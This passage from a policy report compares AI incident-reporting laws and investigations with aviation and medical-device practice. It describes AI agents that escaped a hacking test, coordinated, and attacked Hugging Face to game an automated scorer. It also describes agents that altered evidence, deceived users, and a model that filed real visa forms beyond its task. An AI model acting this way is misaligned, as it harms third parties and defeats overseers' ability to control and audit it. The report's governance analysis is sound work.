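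Many of the missing reports would not have been filed even if staff had immunity. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that staff often did not think of the event as harm, or said that hospitals did not normally record events of that kind. This was reasonable in some cases. The reviewers judged only 43% of the harm preventable, and a nurse may see no reason to report a known side effect of a drug the patient needed. Hospitals also capture more harm events than they used to. An earlier report in 2012 found that they missed 86%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

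HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the events they had recorded, and that even fewer led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring for similar events. ASRS doesn't investigate most of its reports either, but two specialists read every one and know where to send a warning. If a hospital collects reports without paying anyone to read them and send warnings, most will go unused, and collecting more could make the important ones harder to find.

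The inspector general recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm. The agencies accepted the recommendation but had not carried it out when they last reported. The inspector general also recommended that hospital inspectors give priority to holding hospitals accountable for harm, but that recommendation was closed in November 2025 without action.

### Reports on AI medical devices

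The FDA has required reports of harm from medical devices for decades. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined how well this works for AI. They linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023, an average of slightly more than one per device over 14 years. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports: a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports. The four largest product categories in their table add up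 to only 82%, which contradicts that claim but still shows heavy concentration.

The two products may have more reports because they have more users or because their manufacturers report more conscientiously, so this concentration does not show that they are the most dangerous. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

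The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 included the location of the event, which matters a great deal for AI because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in the next, as Epic's sepsis model did. About 32% lacked the event's date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with 13%. Two reports recorded a death, but neither contained any reason to blame the device.

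Better forms would not reveal some failures, because no single case looks like a failure. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but any one healthy patient could have been among the 20% it allowed for, so a doctor would have no malfunction to report. The Michigan researchers had to compare the scores from Epic's first sepsis model with the outcomes of thousands of hospital stays to learn how many cases it missed. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it instead of reporting it.

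*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of devices cleared up to July 2023, found that 5.2% had a reported adverse event and 5.8% had been recalled, so at least a few devices were recalled without a reported adverse event. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. This may be because AI devices are safer or because people are less likely to notice when they fail.

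### Who would report an AI failure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting systems for harm from AI, partly because existing regulators may already have the powers to deal with what the reports reveal. Aviation reporting, the obvious model, depends on pilots, who are unusual witnesses. They are trained to recognise a near miss and would probably die in a crash. They also hold a licence that the FAA can suspend, so the agency can offer not to suspend it in return for a report.

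Few people who witness an AI failure are in that position. When the refund agent wrongly turns a customer away, the customer may believe what it says about the policy, the shop sees only a closed enquiry, and the developer may see nothing. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the developer, the deployer and the user are generally different parties, so each may hold a different part of the evidence. A doctor who corrects the wrong drug in a draft discharge summary has seen a near miss but probably thinks of it as editing. The hospital could have the software log every correction to a drug or an allergy, without requiring extra work or courage from the doctor.

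The closest equivalent to a pilot is an engineer at an AI company who sees an agent do something alarming. The engineer has more to fear from the employer than from a regulator, so protection against dismissal and lawsuits would matter more than a promise to waive fines. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Once NASA removes the names and flight number, a report could come from any of thousands of flights, but a report that an agent escaped from a test environment at a leading AI developer could come from only a few companies, and perhaps from a single team.

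Governments could offer immunity to the companies themselves, but ASRS is a poor guide because it takes reports from individuals. Its immunity requires five years without a violation, which is reasonable for a pilot, but a company whose models hold millions of conversations a day may not go a week without one. Without such a limit, a company could report the same failure repeatedly and never be penalised. It might be better to copy only the rule about evidence, so that regulators could not use a company's report against it but could still penalise it for anything they discovered independently.

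Companies can also run internal schemes, as United did. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, another NASA paper, says these let an organisation tailor its solutions, but warns that fear of liability can distort investigations and that the organisation may suppress information that would embarrass it or help its competitors. Confidential reports to a regulator may not spread lessons to other companies either. Gupta and colleagues complain that financial firms report trading failures involving AI to their regulators, but these failures don't reach public databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on news stories and volunteers. They propose a shared database in which regulators would protect the firms by leaving out dates and giving percentages instead of amounts. They tested the idea only on invented incidents, so we don't yet know whether regulators would contribute real ones.

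Some AI companies already disclose incidents privately to METR, an outside organization that cannot punish them, and METR's collection of 44 cases of misbehaving agents includes some of these. Reports of AI incidents could be easier to verify than a pilot's recollections if the company kept complete logs of what the system received and did.

Still, publicizing an incident is not enough to prevent a repeat. Nine months before an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the press had widely reported that Replit's agent had wiped another company's live data. Anyone could have read those reports, unlike the warning that never reached TWA's pilots. But nobody was responsible for sending them to cloud providers and asking whether an agent could do the same to their customers. Railway added its 48-hour delay only after the PocketOS deletion.

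## Who must report AI incidents, and to whom

No AI law required anyone to tell a public authority about the PocketOS deletion. Existing reporting laws deal mainly with death, injury and catastrophe, and they apply only to the few companies that sell AI for uses EU law treats as high-risk or develop the most capable models. Reporting is voluntary for everyone else. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report, even after an agent breaks out of a test environment.

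### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American industries with reporting systems, including nuclear power, railways and pesticides, and identifies seven choices that anyone designing such a system must make. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, differ on most of these choices.

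| Choice | Options | NASA's scheme | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Learning | Some of each |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders; a regulator or a neutral body | Mostly pilots, controllers and mechanics, to an agency that cannot punish them | Developers and members of the public, to the state's emergency agency |
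| Kind of event | Safety, security or people's rights | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far it went | A flaw, a near miss or actual harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | A yearly anonymised summary |

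Few incident reporting systems are designed for both learning and accountability, because people report less freely to someone who might fine them. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each purpose.

People who notice a failure seldom tell the government. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. A customer cheated by the refund agent will probably also complain to the shop, so if only the developer has a duty to report, the case will be missed unless the shop passes the complaint on. Automated monitoring cannot replace these complaints. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3%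 of incidents.

Most safety incidents do no harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A reporting system that accepts only cases of serious harm therefore misses most of the available evidence, although many of the harmless incidents will be trivial.

Mandatory reporting can change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that identity-theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. But companies also exploit gaps in the wording of reporting rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

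Voluntary systems depend on companies wanting to take part. NASA runs a reporting scheme for American railways modelled on its aviation scheme, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI companies also have almost no trade unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

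Anonymity encourages some people to report, although fear of being identified persists even in anonymous systems. Anonymity also makes it hard to ask the reporter follow-up questions, so most mandatory systems for companies are open or confidential.

### The laws compared

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

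| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | Not routine | In practice 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
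| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not routine | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
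| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | California's definition | 72 hours | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the office | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, also requires incident reporting and takes effect at the start of 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in these three laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. That consensus is mainly about publishing safety frameworks, and the details of reporting still differ. New York gives developers a fifth of the time California does to report the same event. A developer that operates in both states and in Europe may have to send separate reports to three or more authorities. Wei and Heim describe a simpler arrangement at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center,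 which takes reports of spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency.

The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act, described earlier, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, so the reporting duty in Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in September 2025 take a broad view of harm that a system causes "indirectly". They would include harm to a patient whose doctor relied on an AI system's wrong analysis of a scan. This broad reading matters because AI systems often cause harm through people who trust them.

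Deployers have fewer reporting duties than providers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the EU requires reports from both providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but only from providers of general-purpose models. The shop with the refund agent would have no duty under any law in the table, since refunds are not a high-risk use and the shop trains no models. European data-protection law might require the shop to report a breach within 72 hours if the agent gave out a customer's home address, but no reporting law would apply if the agent wrongly refused a thousand refunds.

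### SB 53 and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The state's law, SB 53, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and its wording largely explains the officials' position.

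| What a developer must report | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Far below the law's scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no known injuries |
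| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The ways it lists that a model might contribute include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. The agents did both, but the harm they caused was far below the law's thresholds.

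Only the deception clause covers events in which nobody is harmed, and it sets three conditions. The first is that the event involved deception. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them", but a model can get around a barrier without deceiving anyone. The second is that the event falls outside the exception for tests. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills, but it had not told them to target Hugging Face and was not testing whether they would deceive their developer, so on a natural reading the exception does not apply. The third is that the event demonstrated a "materially" increased risk of catastrophe, which somebody has to judge. An official who gave more weight to the fact that agents attacked another company on their own initiative could reasonably have decided that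 OpenAI had to report.

In most cases the developer decides whether an event must be reported before any official hears of it. Wei and Heim warn that companies use vague thresholds to avoid reporting. They describe car manufacturers that told the American road-safety regulator that a fault was not safety-related. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for that fault.

The California Assembly's analysis of the bill said reporting was meant to track "severe or high-risk events". The law's text does this poorly, because three of the four clauses in its definition of an incident require actual harm. New York adopted the same definition, so an identical incident there in 2027 would raise the same doubts. An earlier version of New York's law had its own definition, tied to harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

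GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, and the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest to fitting what happened. That deadline applies even when no one is injured, so it is much more useful for this kind of incident than a rule that requires injuries.

### Proposals for a wider law

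*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI would define as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

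The word "could" improves the definition because it covers near misses, but the rest of the definition is narrow. OpenAI's agents also compromised part of the company's own research systems, which would not count because no third party was involved. An agent that destroyed another company's files without exposing them might not count either. The emphasis on training also seems slightly misplaced. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the main obstacle in July was the amount of harm the law requires, not the models' stage of development.

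Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an incident at Anthropic in which a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Officials processed none of them, and the department said that its systems had not been compromised. The model did not break through any security or expose any secrets, so Anthropic reported an incident that neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's proposal would clearly have required it to report.

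California Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in September in response to incidents that included agents defeating their developers' security. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends expanding incident reporting. According to the announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report also recommends that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing, order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are recommendations, so SB 53's definition still applies for now.

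#### The case for starting narrow

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, now calls the choice of the narrower law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would have covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including those in which a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested. This description fits the July incident better than anything in SB 53, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased.

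The case for a narrow law is that AI changes quickly and legislators know little about it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, warns that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, but also that late ones may leave people unprotected. It describes SB 53 as meant to produce the evidence for better laws later.

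This is a good argument for leaving safety methods to companies at first, but a weaker one for a high reporting threshold. A law meant to gather evidence should require a lot of it. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, by the companies their agents had breached, and by government evaluators. California is now reconsidering its law because of evidence that the law did not require anyone to report.

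#### Washington and London

The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. No federal statute yet defines an AI incident or sets a reporting deadline, so a company that didn't report one would be defying the administration but not clearly breaking the law. Britain has no general duty to report incidents either. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's rules.

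### Voluntary channels

#### A common form

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Countries can keep their own laws and still collect comparable information. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

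The EU's list of harms is similar but adds thresholds. For example, damage to property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The PocketOS deletion is an incident under the OECD's definition, but under the EU's it could be one only if the agent counted as high-risk, and even then it would probably depend on how serious the damage was. A shared form makes such differences easier to see, but it does not remove them or require anyone to fill it in.

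#### Flaws found by outsiders

A flaw is a weakness that might lead to an incident. Suppose a researcher discovers a sentence that makes the refund agent reveal customers' addresses. If nobody has used it, there is no incident to report, but somebody still needs to fix the flaw. In cybersecurity, researchers normally tell the manufacturer privately and publish after it has had time to fix the problem. Wei and Heim note that writers on AI have recently begun to propose similar arrangements.

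AI complicates this in two ways. A manufacturer can usually patch a security hole, whereas a developer may only be able to make a model's bad behaviour less likely. It is harder to know whom to tell, too. The shop could filter out the sentence within an hour, but only the developer could fix the model for the other 99 shops, and the same sentence might also work on a rival developer's model. A central body that forwarded each report to every affected company would help. Researchers would also need the legal protection for good-faith testing discussed earlier.

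Wei and Heim suggest that flaws may need a separate channel from incidents, because experts find many flaws that ordinary users never would. The two kinds of report also need different handling, because sharing a safety hazard widely helps others avoid it, but sharing details of an unrepaired security weakness could help attackers.

#### Sharing between companies

Disclosing an incident hurts a developer's reputation, while its competitors learn from the incident without being hurt themselves. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) calls this a collective action problem. Each developer would benefit if all of them shared, but none wants to go first without knowing that the others will follow. The paper suggests that developers disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until the law requires more.

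When one company discloses an incident, others may search their records and find incidents they had missed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Some developers had not known about their own incidents until they looked, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). A confidential report that stayed in a state office would not have prompted those searches, which is a drawback of California's secrecy. The state could reduce this drawback by sending developers a short description of each incident without naming the company.

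Matias and Zhang are more worried about models that anyone can download. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. If a downloaded model causes harm on someone else's computer, its developer probably has no record of the event, so requiring developers to report the incidents they discover would achieve nothing. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting on open models and agents. The reports would most likely come from victims, security researchers and companies that host software.

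*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents also file reports, since they may encounter harm that no company sees. For example, an agent could report that another agent had tried to trick it. But METR has documented agents that deceived their users and hid the evidence, so an agent's report on its own conduct deserves little weight without logs to check it against.

### Broad and narrow triggers

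In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues favour a reporting system for AI partly because many of AI's risks depend on context and may appear only after release. This is a reason to prefer broad reporting triggers, because nobody can precisely define a failure that nobody has yet imagined, and a narrow trigger misses warnings. But Wei and Heim note that a low threshold can flood a system with reports of little use.

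Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow trigger produces 50 reports a year, of which 30 contain a useful warning, and a broad trigger produces 10,000, of which 200 do. The broad trigger yields a smaller share of useful reports, 2% against 60%, but staff will still find more warnings with it if they recognise more than 30 of the 200, or 15%. Which trigger works better therefore depends on whether competent staff read the reports.

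Reading incident reports need not be very expensive. NASA spends about $24 on each aviation report. If an AI report cost 50 times as much because someone had to study logs, 10,000 reports a year would cost $12 million. Finding people with the skill to read them may be harder than funding the work. *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

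Regulators can also vary how much they ask for. Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the amount of documentation to the severity of the incident, and Wei and Heim suggest a quick first notice that the company can complete later, which the EU AI Act already allows. Repeated failures need their own rule, because if the refund agent makes the same mistake 200 times a day, a regulator would learn little more from 200 reports than from one report with a count. Sidhu and colleagues list how to handle repeated failures among the questions that existing definitions leave open.

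A sensible rule would require the short notice whenever an AI agent acted outside the limits its operators had set, whether or not it did harm. The Hugging Face attack and the visa applications would both qualify. The PocketOS deletion would be harder to classify, because the agent used a valid token it had found on the user's machine. The rule would have to specify whether an agent's limits are what its operators intended or what its permissions allowed.

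## Independent investigation of serious incidents

A company that must report an incident within 72 hours will rarely know by then why it happened. If the company alone investigates the cause afterwards, it chooses which of its own mistakes to look for. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It is a public agency that neither regulates airlines nor runs air traffic control.

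### How the NTSB works

Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because, as Airways explains, regulators may have contributed to an accident. The FAA writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and directs air traffic, so it would often be judging its own work if it investigated accidents. At the NTSB, five members nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate vote on the cause of an accident and on what to recommend. NTSB (2024) describes the procedure for companies involved in accidents.

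The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section lets National Transportation Safety Board investigators enter an accident site and inspect any related record without the company's consent. The board alone decides who tests the wreckage, how, and who may watch. Since 2024 it can also require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over recorders, the information needed to read them, and the design data needed to simulate the accident independently.

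The NTSB has about 400 employees to cover well over a thousand aviation accidents and incidents a year, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved, on terms it sets out in *The Party System*. The FAA is by law a "party" to every aviation investigation, and the NTSB chooses the others for their technical knowledge. Parties may not send lawyers, and the people they send report to the NTSB. Parties help gather the facts and check the factual report. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, but they can propose findings, which the NTSB publishes.

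A manufacturer that joins an NTSB investigation as a party has close access to the evidence about its own product, and may understand the failed part better than the investigators do. The NTSB can limit this conflict of interest but not remove it. It does enforce its rules. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation into a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information.

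The NTSB looks for the "probable cause" of an accident and does not decide who was to blame. If the cause was a crime, the police or the FBI lead the investigation, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The U.S. Code bars anyone from using the board's report in a civil suit for damages. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court applied this rule and struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it (Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*). The bar does not cover the investigators' factual report, which federal regulations in the eCFR define separately. A victim's family can therefore use the facts but has to prove the cause without the board's findings, which gives companies less reason to fight over the board's conclusions.

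The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each one addressed to the department within 90 days. The answer is public and must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable or the reasons for refusing. The department's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The NTSB then grades the answers, and PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations* lists "Open Unacceptable Response" as one of the grades. Airlines and manufacturers have no such duty to answer, and can ignore a recommendation if they are willing to accept the bad publicity.

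#### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Within six weeks the NTSB had gone through data the FAA already held and counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

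The board issued an urgent recommendation on 11 March to ban helicopters from a stretch of their route whenever jets were using the runways beside it. The FAA, which had restricted the route temporarily after the crash, went further than the board had asked and permanently closed that stretch the same week. Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* notes that the final report blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to a runway approach. An investigator inside the FAA might have reached the same conclusion, but would have had to blame colleagues.

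Progress on other recommendations has been slower. The NTSB had for years urged the use of equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. It analyzed two bills that followed the crash and found that only one would require this equipment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face.

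Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that these agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours but expected an automated scorer to disqualify them for the method they had used. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, yet METR found none that tried to alert a human.

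Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it admitted this publicly a day later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

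METR was originally going to visit OpenAI once, for two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method could easily miss agents that had declined to take part. When METR raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some METR already had. METR then picked 100 messages at random and checked whether its transcripts included the agent that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a sensible test of completeness, although OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

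METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly because the transcripts were too long for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words, and one person reading eight hours a day would take about 22 years to finish them.

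The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. A rival developer's model could have repeated some of the work as a check, but OpenAI would have had to share its confidential records with a competitor.

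The agents had also altered some of the evidence, a problem that air accident investigators rarely face. METR found changes in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful changes might have left no trace. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, though METR thought it unlikely that they had materially changed the messages.

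#### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's remedies would work, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May, before the period investigated.

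OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from an outline of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. METR stated on the report's first page that OpenAI had cut nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR had marked a gap. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

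METR said that it depends on good relations with AI companies and had worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR refuses fees, but it still has the dependence on access described earlier.

#### Objections and a reply

Critics said that three people were too few, that the scope was far too narrow, and that investigators should not rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. Some said an investigation should not be called independent if the company being investigated could edit the result and refuse access next time. One thought METR should have withdrawn publicly instead of publishing on those terms.

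METR had responded in advance to some of these criticisms. It argued that involving outsiders early was very valuable, that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had supplied more data when asked, and that the exercise set an excellent precedent. Some of the critics agreed that the result was much better than having only OpenAI's account. METR's report also changed the public picture of the attack, which the press had generally described as an attempt to steal answers. Still, the objection about scope seems right, because readers learned a great deal about what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it or whether the company had fixed the problem.

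| | NTSB after an air accident | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | The board's | By agreement with OpenAI |
| Scope | The board sets it | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions |
| Access | A legal right to enter, inspect and demand data | Whatever OpenAI agreed to share |
| Tests | The board controls them | The team designed its own analysis but could not run the main model |
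| Funding | Public money | No fee, but about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits |
| Company's role | Helps to gather and check facts, with no part in the analysis | Supplied data, commented on drafts and could redact |
| Conclusion | Probable cause | What the agents did and the reasons they gave |
| Use in damages suits | The law bars the board's report | No such rule, even in California's lawsuit over the attack |
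| Recommendations | The Transportation Secretary must answer those sent to the department | None that OpenAI had to answer |
| Time taken | Usually 12 to 24 months | Four weeks |

OpenAI was also freer to speak in public than an aircraft manufacturer is during an NTSB investigation. It presented its own version at a security conference on 5 August, while METR was still investigating, and published its own report on the same day as METR's. METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and had no mandate to check it. A manufacturer that behaved this way could lose its access, as Boeing did.

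METR's clearest advantage was speed. A developer may replace a model several times during an 18-month investigation, and other companies need to know quickly whether their own agents might behave the way the model did. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that such investigations begin with a narrow inquiry to establish the basic facts, followed by a full one lasting weeks or months. The NTSB similarly publishes a preliminary report, usually within about a month.

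### Evidence for a root cause

Suppose the online shop's refund agent pays 300 undeserved refunds over a weekend. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of such an incident into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, such as a recent update that trained the model to please customers. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a database outage that prevents the agent from seeing purchase dates. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, such as misreading a date the agent could see. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. Several causes may combine, and investigators could not identify them from the payment records alone.

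Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators use logs, system documentation and tool records, and have access to the model if the incident is serious enough. METR's proposal also includes staff interviews and training data.

| Evidence | What it could show about the refunds | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including the model's written reasoning | What the agent read and did before each payment | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps and none with times for individual actions |
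| System documentation and change logs | Whether an update came just before the first bad refund | Some background on the main model, partly redacted in the published report |
| Tool records | Whether the order database was working | A copy of the message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| A runnable copy of the same model version | Whether the agent repeats the mistake, and which change stops it | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
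| Staff interviews | Who changed the settings, and who saw the complaints | Nine researchers |
| Training data | Whether training had rewarded similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it kept METR from running the experiments most likely to explain the behaviour.

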